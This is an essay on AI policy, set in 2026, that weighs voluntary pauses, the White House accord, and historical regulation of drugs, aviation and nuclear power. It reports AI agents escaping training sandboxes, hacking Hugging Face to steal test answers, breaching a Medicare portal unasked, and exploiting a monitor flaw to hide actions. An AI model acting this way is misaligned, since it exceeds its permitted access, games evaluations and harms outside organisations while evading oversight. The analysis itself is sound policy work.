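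In September, one of OpenAI's agents reached an outside chatbot from a training environment that was supposed to have no internet access. OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models, for the second time in three months according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. In November, OpenAI confirmed in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it was also holding back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

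Anthropic paused some of its own work in August, after its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests. At the end of November its chief executive announced that the company had also put off pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model. Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, adds that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new model to improve future ones.

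| Company and month | What it held back | How long | What came before |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | One kind of training, and its largest planned training run | Two weeks, and until 28 August | The Hugging Face break-in |
| Anthropic, August | Outside hacking tests and the riskier training exercises | Several weeks | Break-ins at three organisations |
| OpenAI, September | Training of its most capable models | 11 days | An agent's access to an outside chatbot |
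| OpenAI, autumn | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Still held back in mid-November | Doubts about the model's behaviour in tests |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | No incident that caused it, according to the company |

### Restraint or reaction?

No law required any of these delays, and neither company waited for its rivals to stop too. In a simple race with one winner, a firm that stops on its own may lose everything, so the delays are some evidence that AI developers have less to lose by stopping. Anthropic's November delay is the most persuasive example. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that neither a security incident nor a credible concern about one had caused it.

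*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that a careful company can lead others to be more careful. When someone accepts a job at Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that almost every time, a few such messages make those companies more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top". His evidence is his own recollection. However, OpenAI did follow Anthropic in promising to admit embedded evaluators, who are outside experts with nearly the same access as employees.

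The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that the companies are doing what they promised. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he writes that they have let evaluators in but have not given them full employee-like access, partly to protect trade secrets. He also thinks a company could easily write a risk report that looks thorough but reveals little.

The timing of the other delays suggests that firms were reacting to problems more than anticipating them. Three of the five came after a model had escaped its test or training environment. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that report is right, OpenAI had the information it needed to act earlier and did not use it.

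The companies were also under growing legal pressure. By October, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), federal regulators, state attorneys general and private plaintiffs were investigating or suing AI developers more aggressively, several states had passed safety laws, and Congress was considering one. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public. Its November delay may not have been prompted by an incident, but it came when a reputation for caution was unusually valuable.

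OpenAI's September pause shows that a company's checks on itself can be useful but limited. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI had cut many of the links between its training systems and the internet, but kept some for tasks such as logging. During the September pause, it set AI agents to attack the remaining links. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the agents found weaknesses in almost every one. OpenAI then barred its most advanced models from the internet during training. The pause therefore led to repairs of weaknesses that the August pause had left in place.

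OpenAI also decided for itself when it was safe to resume training, whereas the owner of Peach Bottom could not restart its reactors until the NRC agreed. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* dates the restart to 1 October. Three weeks later, two outside groups that had reviewed the company's systems, METR and Redwood Research, disclosed faults they had found earlier in the year. One fault could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the company's monitors. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* reports that OpenAI told the groups it had fixed the faults that affected its safeguards, but that they had not verified this.

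The delays show that leading developers will give up several weeks of progress without a legal order, but none has yet had to let a rival overtake it, so it is unclear whether one would. Anthropic's revised policy suggests that it might not, and Amodei presents the new measures as experiments, not permanent commitments, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. He wants binding rules because a single company that doesn't comply could put the public in danger, a reason the DNA sellers might also give. He says that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

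Many employees of frontier AI companies also want outside help. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, also by Mowshowitz, reproduces a request from 1,224 of them. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Trump's preferred term for artificial intelligence. The accord creates no new legal requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Trump called it morally binding and said the companies should police themselves, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "a start".

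The companies agreed to four layers of control. Each company will monitor its models for dangerous abilities and for attempts to hack other systems. An internal team will check that the monitoring works, and an outside auditor will check it again. A committee of independent directors will receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any faults. The text, which Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes at length, adds that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time.

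Unlike the 2023 pledges, the accord has had some follow-up. Officials met the companies on 3 December and agreed on deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists them. By 31 December, each company is to have its internal team and outside auditor, and to announce how its controls will work. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards, and it "will aim" to have held its first board review. Outsiders can at least check whether a company has met the deadline for hiring an auditor, while many of the 2023 pledges were harder to check.

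The quality of the audits will be harder to judge. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that there is no common auditor or testing method. Each company hires its own auditor, and an auditor who depends on a client's fees has a reason to be lenient, as steamboat inspectors did under the Act of 1838.

Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, measured how much this matters by running an experiment with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there had to hire auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors often reported readings just under the legal limit when the true figure was above it. For a random half of the factories in the study, the researchers assigned the auditors by lot, paid them from a common fund and had other engineers repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less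 likely to pass a factory that was over the limit, and the factories then polluted less.

The AI companies could copy much of this without a new law by paying into a common fund and letting someone else assign the auditors. They have already agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, but Crowell & Moring warns that even those meetings may raise antitrust concerns. The factories in Gujarat also had a regulator who could punish them for what the auditors found.

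### What the nuclear operators had

| Scheme | Who checks a firm | What happens if it falls short | Can outsiders undercut it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| INPO | A team from INPO and other operators | Shame before its peers, dearer insurance, and possible closure by the NRC | No, every operator belongs |
| Responsible Care before certification | The firm itself | Very little | Yes |
| DNA screening consortium | The firm itself, for each order | It may lose its membership | Yes |
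| White House accord | An auditor the firm hires | Its own directors must see that it fixes the fault | Yes |

INPO differs from the other schemes in every column, so four cases can't show which difference mattered most. Joining Responsible Care seems to have prevented accidents even though enforcement was weak, which suggests that firms follow their own codes fairly well when an accident would hurt them too. The chemical codes failed where the harm fell on strangers, as with emissions. Only INPO combined inspectors from outside the firm with a regulator who could close a plant.

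Fear of a shared disaster helped create both INPO and Responsible Care, so fear alone is not enough to make firms keep to their standards. The fear fades, and investors may be satisfied with a good code that nobody enforces. INPO kept up the pressure by showing every chief executive each year how his plants compared with everyone else's. AI developers have no such comparison. The six firms in the accord could produce one more easily than dozens of electricity companies could, although it would be difficult to compare safeguards without revealing what the models can do.

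Even a good inspectorate would help more with some AI dangers than with others. Each firm that improves its containment removes part of the risk that a developer's own model escapes its control, much as each improved reactor removed part of the risk of a nuclear accident. But criminals who want to use a model to build a weapon will look for the developer with the weakest safeguards, and the DNA sellers' experience suggests that an agreement covering most of the market would still leave them developers outside it to use.

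## What regulation and state ownership have achieved and cost

A law binds the firms that would stay out of a voluntary agreement, but its rules may be too weak, regulators may rely too heavily on the firms they regulate, or strict rules may keep useful products from people who need them. The United States has regulated medicines, aircraft and nuclear power for decades. Its government also owned the nuclear weapons industry outright.

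### Poison in a children's medicine

In 1937 a Tennessee company began selling sulfanilamide, a new drug for infections, as a sweet liquid that children would take. The company had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a chemical relative of antifreeze, without testing the mixture for toxicity. *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act* (1995) counts 105 deaths from the mixture.

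The 1906 law did not require a safety test before sale. According to The Spectator (1962), officials could seize the medicine only because the word "elixir" falsely implied that it contained alcohol. They recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons made, and the unrecovered medicine caused all the deaths.

The company was well placed to discover that its product was dangerous, but this protected nobody because it had not looked. Giving the mixture to a few animals would have revealed the danger.

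A bill to replace the 1906 law had been stalled in Congress for five years, according to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The deaths led Congress to pass it in June 1938. A manufacturer now had to send the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe, and could normally sell it after 60 days unless the agency objected. The law seems to have slowed the introduction of new drugs only modestly, since companies still introduced about 40 new chemical entities (drugs made of a single chemical that nobody has sold before) a year in the 1950s.

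The best evidence for the 1938 rule is thalidomide, a sedative that went on sale in West Germany in 1957 and later in dozens of other countries. It caused severe deformities in about 10,000 babies. Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, held up approval in the United States because she thought the tests were inadequate. Seidman reports in *The Politics of Policy Analysis* that ten deformed babies were born to American women who got the drug within the country. The company seeking approval had given 2.5 million "experimental" tablets to 1,200 doctors, who did not have to tell their patients that the drug was being tested.

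Luck played a part in keeping thalidomide off the US market. The Cato Institute (2024), a think tank sceptical of regulation, points out that the FDA never rejected the drug. The agency was still reviewing it when news of birth defects came from Europe, and might eventually have approved it. But making sellers wait for approval allows time for such news to arrive.

Diethylene glycol also still kills people where nobody tests medicines for it. In 2022, about 70 children died after taking imported cough syrups in the Gambia, which had no laboratory for testing drugs.

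### Proof that a drug works

Thalidomide led to a second, much stricter law in 1962. Companies now had to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, and they needed the FDA's permission before testing it on people. The agency also no longer had a deadline for ruling on new drugs. Seidman illustrates the burden with Parke-Davis, whose applications ran to 27 pages for a drug in 1938, 430 pages for another in 1958, and about 72,000 pages for an anaesthetic in 1968.

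*An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (Peltzman, 1973) gives the best-known estimate of the cost. The average number of new chemical entities fell from 41.5 a year in 1951–62 to 16.1 in 1963–70. To estimate how many there would have been without the law, Peltzman assumed that companies have a target number of drugs on the market, which rises with prescription sales and spending on doctors, and that each year they close part of the gap between the current number and the target.

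Peltzman fitted this model to the years 1948–62, and it tracked them well, including a fall from 63 new entities in 1959 to 27 just before the law passed. For the years after 1962, it predicted about 41 a year. He attributed the whole shortfall of 25 a year to the law.

Having fewer new drugs harms patients only if the missing ones would have been useful. Peltzman therefore estimated how much new drugs were worth to patients beyond what they paid, which economists call consumer surplus. If the demand curve is a straight line, this surplus is the area of a triangle. The triangle's height is the gap between the actual price and the price at which nobody would buy, and its width is the quantity sold.

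| | New drugs before the law | New drugs after the law |
|---|---|---|
| Price at which nobody would buy (older drugs = 1) | 1.872 | 1.390 |
| Actual price (older drugs = 1) | 1.199 | 1.094 |
| Share of prescriptions in their categories | 12.6% | 5.5% |
| Yearly sales in those categories | $1.22 billion | $1.20 billion |
| Yearly consumer surplus | $52 million | $10 million |

The surplus before the law is ½ × (1.872 − 1.199) × 0.126 × $1.22 billion, or about $52 million. Patients lose the difference, $42 million a year, for as long as they would have used the missing drugs. If they would have used them forever, each year's missing drugs cost patients $420 million at a 10% discount rate.

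Demand for new drugs hardly dropped once doctors had tried them, as it should have if salesmen had been fooling doctors before 1962. Drugs introduced in 1960–62 still had the same average share of prescriptions four years later. After allowing for the small changes he found and for weaker price competition, Peltzman concluded that the law cost patients the equivalent of a 5 to 10% tax on the $5 billion they spent on drugs.

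### How well the estimate holds up

Peltzman also checked his result against expert judgement, but this evidence is more mixed than his conclusion. By his classification, the American Medical Association's drug handbook cast doubt on 16 of 80 new chemical entities (20%) from 1960–62, and on 9 of 94 (about 10%) from 1964–70. He discounted this fall because there was about a 7% risk that it was due to chance, and because money wasted on doubtful drugs was about a third of the surplus in both periods.

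Peltzman's main calculation leaves out the products that regulators had most reason to remove under the 1962 law. Most new drug products before 1962 were combinations of existing drugs, which the handbook criticised heavily, and he counted them as neither a gain nor a loss. The law also applied to drugs already on sale, and by 1984 the FDA had reviewed about 3,400 older products and found more than 1,000 of them ineffective.

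Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas instead object, in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, that Peltzman's method attributes to the law the effects of anything else that changed after 1962. Scientists may have already made the easy discoveries, thalidomide may have made doctors wary of new drugs, and better safety science may have made testing more expensive regardless of what the law required.

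One study compared the United States with Britain, which otherwise faced the same changes but did not require formal proof of effectiveness until 1971. Over the 1960s, the number of new drugs per unit of research spending fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. This suggests that the American requirement roughly doubled the cost of discovering a drug, and that other causes mattered at least as much. The true effect may be larger, since British companies also designed drugs for the American market and had to meet American rules there.

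At a Senate hearing in 1973, Gaylord Nelson challenged Peltzman to name one important drug that Americans were missing. Seidman reports that Peltzman, who said he was not a pharmacologist, had mentioned two British heart drugs, practolol and oxprenolol. Practolol turned out to be a poor example, because its maker withdrew it from general use in 1975 after it damaged the eyes of many patients and the abdominal lining of others.

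Even so, the complaint about delay was sound. According to Seidman, one official who distrusted drug companies could block heart drugs on his own, and the FDA approved no new ones between 1968 and 1972. The head of the agency said he could find no congressional hearing into a failure to approve a drug, while hearings into approvals were too frequent to count. This is strong evidence that officials have more to fear from a visible disaster than from an invisible delay.

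Some of the delay came from a shortage of staff. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies fees to hire more reviewers. *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (Philipson and colleagues, 2008) estimates that the faster approvals saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, and that drugs later withdrawn as unsafe took no more than 56,000.

### Why airlines asked for rules

American aviation before 1926 was lightly regulated, and, unusually, the sellers themselves wanted more regulation. Anyone could build an aeroplane and sell rides in it. The Coolidge Foundation says the young airlines faced a sceptical public and had no liability insurance, airports or marked routes. A careful airline had no good way to prove it was careful, and a crash by a stunt pilot frightened its customers too.

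*A Historical Perspective*, an official history, says that industry leaders thought the aeroplane could not reach its commercial potential without federal safety standards. Boeing's *Cleared for takeoff* (2025) gives a similar account. The companies also wanted help with costs. EBSCO's *Air Commerce Act Creates a Federal Airways System* notes that they were too small to maintain the lighted routes the Post Office had built for its mail planes.

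The Air Commerce Act of 1926 gave the Secretary of Commerce power to license pilots, certify aircraft, investigate accidents and run the airways. The first regulations came out that December. They followed many conferences with pilots, operators and manufacturers, according to the FAA's *William P MacCracken Jr*.

In 1930 about 28 passengers died for every 100 million passenger-miles on American scheduled flights, slightly higher than the death rate from steamboat explosions in the late 1820s. By 1940 the rate had fallen to about three. Yearly deaths still rose slightly, because traffic had grown more than tenfold.

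Total deaths later fell too, from more than 2,000 in airliner crashes in 1972 to fewer than a hundred in 2017, even though far more people flew in 2017. *Airline Safety: Still Getting Better?* (Barnett and Reig Torra, 2024) puts the worldwide risk at one passenger death per 350,000 boardings in 1968–77 and one per 13.7 million in 2018–22.

It is hard to say how much of the improvement in airline safety came from regulation, because no large country left airline safety to the market. Jet engines, radar and flight simulators all helped, and airlines have good reason to keep their passengers alive. But public investigators also published what they learned from each crash, which a firm facing a lawsuit would rather not do. Every airline could then correct a fault that had killed another airline's passengers.

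Controls on airline fares and routes were much less useful. The Civil Aeronautics Board set these from 1938, and in forty years it did not let any new company become a major national airline. Congress abolished the controls in 1978 but kept the safety rules. Fares fell, and flying continued to become safer.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which now certifies aircraft, has always relied on manufacturers for some of the work. The U.S. *Air Commerce Act* (1926) already let the Secretary of Commerce accept technical reports from a manufacturer's qualified employees. By the 2010s, Boeing employees were doing much of the FAA's checking of new Boeing aircraft.

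Boeing was hurrying to match a fuel-saving Airbus, so it put larger engines on the 737, a design from the 1960s, and added software that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated it was too high. The software relied on one sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two. Boeing made the software more powerful during development, but some FAA officials still thought it activated only in rare high-speed conditions, and they agreed to leave it out of the pilots' manual. In October 2018 and March 2019, false readings triggered the software on two flights, which crashed and killed 346 people.

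Boeing also had a commercial reason to play down the change. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training to move to the new model. The House transportation committee's final report on the aircraft (2020) cites a 2016 Boeing survey of employees who did the FAA's work, in which 39% of those who answered the question said they had felt undue pressure. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that without a fix the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the fix, and grounded them after the second crash, later than most other countries did.

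The Boeing 737 MAX crashes, usually discussed as a failure of regulation, are also evidence against relying on liability and reputation. Both should have given Boeing strong reasons to be careful, because it could pay for the harm, the victims were easy to identify, and its airline customers expected to buy from it for decades. The crashes cost Boeing more than $20 billion, but the prospect of such a loss had not made it careful enough.

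The FAA's acting head told the Senate in 2019 that doing all the work itself would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion a year. Boeing's losses would have covered that for eleven years. Money would have solved only part of the problem, because the people who best understand a new aircraft are usually the ones designing it. In 2020 Congress kept the system but tightened it, giving the FAA more control over the company employees who act on its behalf and forbidding their managers to interfere.

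### Atomic energy as a state monopoly

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made the American government the only legal owner of nuclear fuel and of the plants that produced it. Private companies ran the plants as contractors for the Atomic Energy Commission. A second Act in 1954 let companies own reactors under licence, though few wanted to build them until the Price-Anderson Act limited their liability. The commission was supposed to both promote and regulate nuclear power. Critics thought it could not do both, and in 1974 Congress gave licensing to a separate body, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

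The weapons plants remained outside the NRC's control. Hanford, in Washington State, made plutonium from 1944 and released about 700,000 curies of radioactive iodine into the air, most of it in the first few years. One night in December 1949, its staff deliberately released about 8,000 curies to test ways of detecting Soviet plants, compared with about 15 curies released in the Three Mile Island accident. The government told people living downwind almost nothing until 1986.

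Hanford also stored 56 million gallons of radioactive waste in underground tanks, and more than a third of the tanks are thought to have leaked. In 1989 the FBI raided Rocky Flats, a bomb factory near Denver, to look for environmental crimes. The contractor later pleaded guilty and paid $18.5 million. The Department of Energy, which inherited the plants, expects the remaining clean-up of its sites to cost more than $500 billion, about thirty times what the Price-Anderson pool could pay after an accident at a commercial reactor.

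The evidence of injuries is weaker than the evidence of contamination. A federal study of more than 3,000 people who had lived near Hanford as children found no link between their estimated radiation dose and thyroid disease. But the doses were hard to reconstruct after forty years of secrecy.

These plants had production targets and did not compete for customers. The agency that set the targets also judged safety. Until a court disagreed in 1984, it maintained that the federal law on hazardous waste did not apply to its weapons plants. It also promised to cover its contractors' liabilities. Outsiders could not inspect the plants, and for many years they could not learn enough to sue. The Soviet Union had a similar problem at Chernobyl. Officials had known since 1983 that inserting the reactor's control rods could briefly raise its power, but they did not correct the fault or properly warn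 the operators.

### What made reactors expensive

By contrast, no member of the American public is known to have died from radiation released by a commercial reactor, but reactors became too expensive for most utilities to build. *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) puts the cost of some reactors begun around 1967 at less than $1,000 per kilowatt of capacity in 2010 prices, excluding interest. Many reactors still unfinished at the time of the Three Mile Island accident cost several times as much.

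The physicist Bernard Cohen argued in *The Nuclear Energy Option* (1990) that tightening rules had quadrupled the cost of a plant. The worst increases came from changes during construction, when crews had to tear out finished work and wait for new drawings. If a utility has spent $1 billion on a half-built plant and pays 10% interest, a two-year delay costs it $210 million in interest alone.

Charles Komanoff, an energy analyst, accepted in *Power Plant Cost Escalation* (1981) that new rules had raised costs, but thought most of the rules addressed real faults that appeared as more reactors ran. In 1975, for example, a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama set fire to cables while using a candle to look for air leaks, and the fire disabled much of the emergency cooling. The plant had passed its licensing review even though cables for separate safety systems were close enough to burn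 together. Rerouting cables in other plants was expensive, but it addressed this hazard.

The more recent *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates et al., 2020) attributes less of the rise in costs to regulation. It found that more than half of the increase between 1976 and 1987 came from indirect costs, such as engineering and the supervision of workers. But extra rules also require engineers and supervisors, so Cohen would count much of that spending as regulation, while his opponents would call it bad management.

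South Korea's reactors became cheaper as its state-owned utility repeated the same designs, so strict licensing need not make costs rise forever. But the utility supplied the cost figures, and in 2012 and 2013 investigators found that suppliers had forged safety certificates for thousands of parts.

Expensive reactors can also harm bystanders if utilities burn coal instead. *Electricity Generation and Health* (Markandya and Wilkinson, 2007) estimates that air pollution from European coal plants killed about 25 people per terawatt-hour. A large reactor produces about eight terawatt-hours a year, so replacing it with such coal plants would cause about 200 deaths a year. American utilities cancelled more than 100 reactors, many because of slow growth in demand and high interest rates. But if safety rules caused even ten of the cancellations, and coal plants replaced those reactors, the rules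 may have caused more deaths than they prevented.

### Were the regulators captured?

The economic historian Law describes the theory that firms seek regulation to keep out competitors. The theory fits the Civil Aeronautics Board well but not the 1962 drug law, which Peltzman himself found hard to explain as a way of creating a cartel. It also fits nuclear regulation badly, because a regulator captured by the industry would not have imposed rules that helped to stop the industry from growing.

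OxyContin, a strong opioid painkiller, is a more worrying case. In 1995 the FDA approved it and let the maker state on the label that the drug's slow release was believed to reduce abuse, although the maker had no trial showing this. The official who led the medical review later took a job with the company. Yearly American deaths involving prescription opioids rose from about 3,400 in 1999 to 17,000 in 2017. Other companies' drugs and careless prescribing also contributed to the deaths, but the FDA had the power to demand evidence for the claim and didn't.

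These failures need different remedies. The steamboat law of 1838 and the drug law of 1906 required too little of firms, and results improved when Congress required more. The 737 MAX and OxyContin were subject to demanding laws, but officials relied on what the companies told them. Officials with enough staff and independence to check those claims would have helped more than additional rules. Stricter rules would have worsened the problem of drugs and reactors never reaching the market, while faster reviews and fewer changes during construction would have reduced it.

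The argument that regulators know less than firms is strongest for complex, fast-changing products such as aircraft software. It is weaker where a regulator can make the firm find out what nobody yet knows. The FDA, for example, can require a drug trial without understanding the drug better than its inventor does.

### Which arrangements were stable?

| Arrangement | Competitive stability | Safety stability | Institutional stability |
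|---|---|---|---|
| Drug approval since 1938 | Mostly, since rivals must run the same kinds of test | Mixed: no repeat of 1937, but opioid deaths grew for years | Yes |
| Aviation safety rules since 1926 | Mostly, though Boeing gained for a time by disclosing less | Yes, per journey and eventually in total | Yes |
| Licensed nuclear power | Yes | Yes so far in the United States | Yes for the rules, not for construction |
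| State weapons plants | Not tested, since they had no competitors | No | For about forty years, mostly in secret |

Unlike the steamboat owners' market, the three regulated industries kept their basic arrangements through serious accidents, largely because new rules were added after each one, as Congress did after thalidomide and the 737 MAX. Lawmakers seldom remove such rules later, so protection and cost tend to rise together. The nuclear regulatory system survived Three Mile Island, but between 1978 and 2013 no American company began building a reactor that it later finished.

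## How frontier AI resembles and differs from the earlier cases

Frontier AI shares something with each of the earlier technologies but closely matches none of them. A nuclear regulator, for example, knows how many reactors it oversees and where each one is. An AI model is a very large file that can do damage in another country while its developer is still testing it. The table compares the technologies on seven points that affected how well courts, agreements and regulators worked.

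| Technology | Who is harmed | How fast harm appears | Can victims trace it? | Largest plausible loss | Can release be undone? | Suppliers | How easily copied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steamboats | Mostly people on board | At once | Yes | Over 1,000 deaths | Yes | Hundreds of owners | Fairly easily, by skilled mechanics |
| Leaded petrol | Mostly strangers | Over decades | No | Hundreds of millions of IQ points | Sales can stop, but the damage remains | One main additive maker at first, many refiners | By anyone with a chemical plant |
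| Nuclear power | Workers and neighbours | Hours, or years for cancers | The accident yes, a single cancer rarely | $90 billion or more | A plant can close, but contamination remains | A few reactor makers, dozens of operators | With great difficulty |
| Chemical plants | Workers and neighbours | At once, or years for emissions | Explosions yes, emissions seldom | Thousands of deaths | A plant can close, but contamination remains | Hundreds of companies | By anyone with a similar plant |
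| Gene synthesis | Potentially anyone | Days to weeks | With difficulty | A pandemic | Not if a virus spreads | Dozens of companies | More and more easily |
| Medicines | Mostly patients | Hours to years | Often, with enough data | Over 100,000 deaths | Mostly, by recall | Hundreds of companies | Easily, but each dose has to be made |
| Aviation | Mostly passengers | At once | Yes | Hundreds of deaths in a crash | Yes, by grounding | Two main makers of large airliners | With great difficulty |
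| Frontier AI | Users and strangers | Hours to years | Sometimes | Disputed, up to human extinction | Only while the developer keeps the file | About five leading American developers, with rivals close behind | At almost no cost once the file is public |

Most of the historical loss figures come from real disasters, such as the *Sultana*, Bhopal and Fukushima. The figure for medicines covers American deaths involving prescription opioids. Only the entry for gene synthesis is a projection, because nobody has started a pandemic with synthetic DNA. Nobody could recall a virus once it had begun to spread, whereas officials recovered nearly all of the poisonous elixir of 1937 and regulators could ground the 737 MAX.

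The entries for AI need more defence because its record is short. Much of the evidence comes from break-ins by AI agents in 2026.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, and had made them less likely to refuse. According to OpenAI (2026), the models could reach the outside world only through a program that fetched software packages. They found a flaw in the program that its maker didn't know about, and used it to get onto the internet. They inferred that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, might hold the answers to the test. They used stolen login details and other unknown flaws to take the answers from Hugging Face's production database.

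Hugging Face noticed the intrusion itself and announced it within days, on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several login credentials, but no sign of tampering with its public models. Hugging Face didn't yet know whose AI had attacked it. eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack* notes that Hugging Face could not tell whether the attacker was using a company's hosted model or one anyone can download.

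OpenAI had spotted odd activity on its own side. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, it learned the rest when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and found that Hugging Face had already done so. OpenAI took public responsibility on 21 July. Its models had also entered four accounts on other companies' services.

The disclosure was quick, but Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company had missed several earlier signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. The account of those weeks comes largely from OpenAI. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company asked the outside investigators, METR and Redwood Research, to examine only 7 to 13 July.

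Rather than sue OpenAI, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked it for $100 million worth of computing power to build better defences, according to TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026). The Russian article *Hugging Face потребовала от OpenAI $100 млн после инцидента с ИИ-атакой* (2026) reports his explanation that a company of about 200 people had neither the resources nor the wish for a long legal fight with the largest AI developers. In early August he said only that the talks were going well.

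A public interest law group did sue OpenAI in September, according to Lotz (2026) in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*, reports that the group wants an order to stop OpenAI's agents from hacking again and that OpenAI calls the case meritless. Such an order would not compensate Hugging Face.

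### Anthropic's three breaches and the Medicare portal

Anthropic found similar incidents when it checked its own tests after OpenAI's admission. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) reports that Anthropic's models had gained unauthorised access to the production systems of three organisations during hacking tests. Anthropic disclosed this on 30 July. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026) dates the faulty tests back to April, so the earliest breach may have stayed hidden for at least three months. One model's malicious software package ran on 15 systems. No payment to the organisations is publicly known.

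The Australian case took even longer to come out. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from emails and messages tabled in parliament. On 19 June, an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending when one government body's site denied it some unpublished data. Though nobody had asked it to hack anything, the agent then broke into a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, which runs the public health insurance scheme Medicare, and took some non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

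OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, 54 days after it happened, after going back through billions of test and training runs. OpenAI waited another 29 days before emailing an inbox that Services Australia keeps for tips from the public. Staff opened the email a day and a half later, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email. The breach was public by 24 September, 14 weeks after it happened. Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (2026) reports that an inquiry would consider whether OpenAI could face criminal charges.

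OpenAI will probably face no consequences for the hack. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* predicts none, reporting that the agent broke no current law, that the police had opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, and that the prime minister called the hack minor.

### Who gets hurt, and who finds out

The victims of these break-ins had no part in the work that harmed them. The agents were running in the developers' own tests and training, so no customer could have protected the victims by refusing to buy. AI products can also hurt the people who use them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers trained language models to sound warmer. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe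 medical advice, yet scored about as well as before on standard tests.

A drug acts on the body in the same way whether or not the patient is in a trial, but AI models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, according to Bengio and colleagues, and can behave differently in each. A clean test result is therefore weaker evidence of how an AI model will behave in real use than a good trial is of how a drug will act.

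Tracing the harm depended largely on the developers. Hugging Face caught its intruder but could not identify it, and Services Australia seems not to have noticed the breach until OpenAI emailed it. Nobody could trace the harm from leaded petrol to a single injurer, but here one company was responsible and had the records to prove it. The company still had to choose to check those records and tell someone. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged to the Australian parliament that notifying victims was at their discretion.

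If a developer has to pay for each breach it reports but not for those that stay secret, accident law gives it a reason not to search its records. OpenAI and Anthropic did search, which somewhat harmed their reputations. Detection can also become much faster. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026) reports that OpenAI introduced live monitoring of its tests and said this let it warn the state of New South Wales within 48 hours of another intrusion.

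### How bad it could get

The direct damage in 2026 was small. Even the $100 million that Delangue asked for is about half a day's revenue for OpenAI at the rate reported in September. No AI accident has killed people on the scale of Bhopal or is known to have caused a billion dollars of damage. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion in a copyright settlement, but that was for copying books, which is a different kind of harm.

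A few years without a catastrophe are weak evidence that the risk is low, though. If the chance of a catastrophe had been 10% a year since the end of 2022, when chatbots became popular, there would still have been a 66% chance of none in four years. The models have also changed so much that the record of the early ones is a poor guide to the risk from the present ones.

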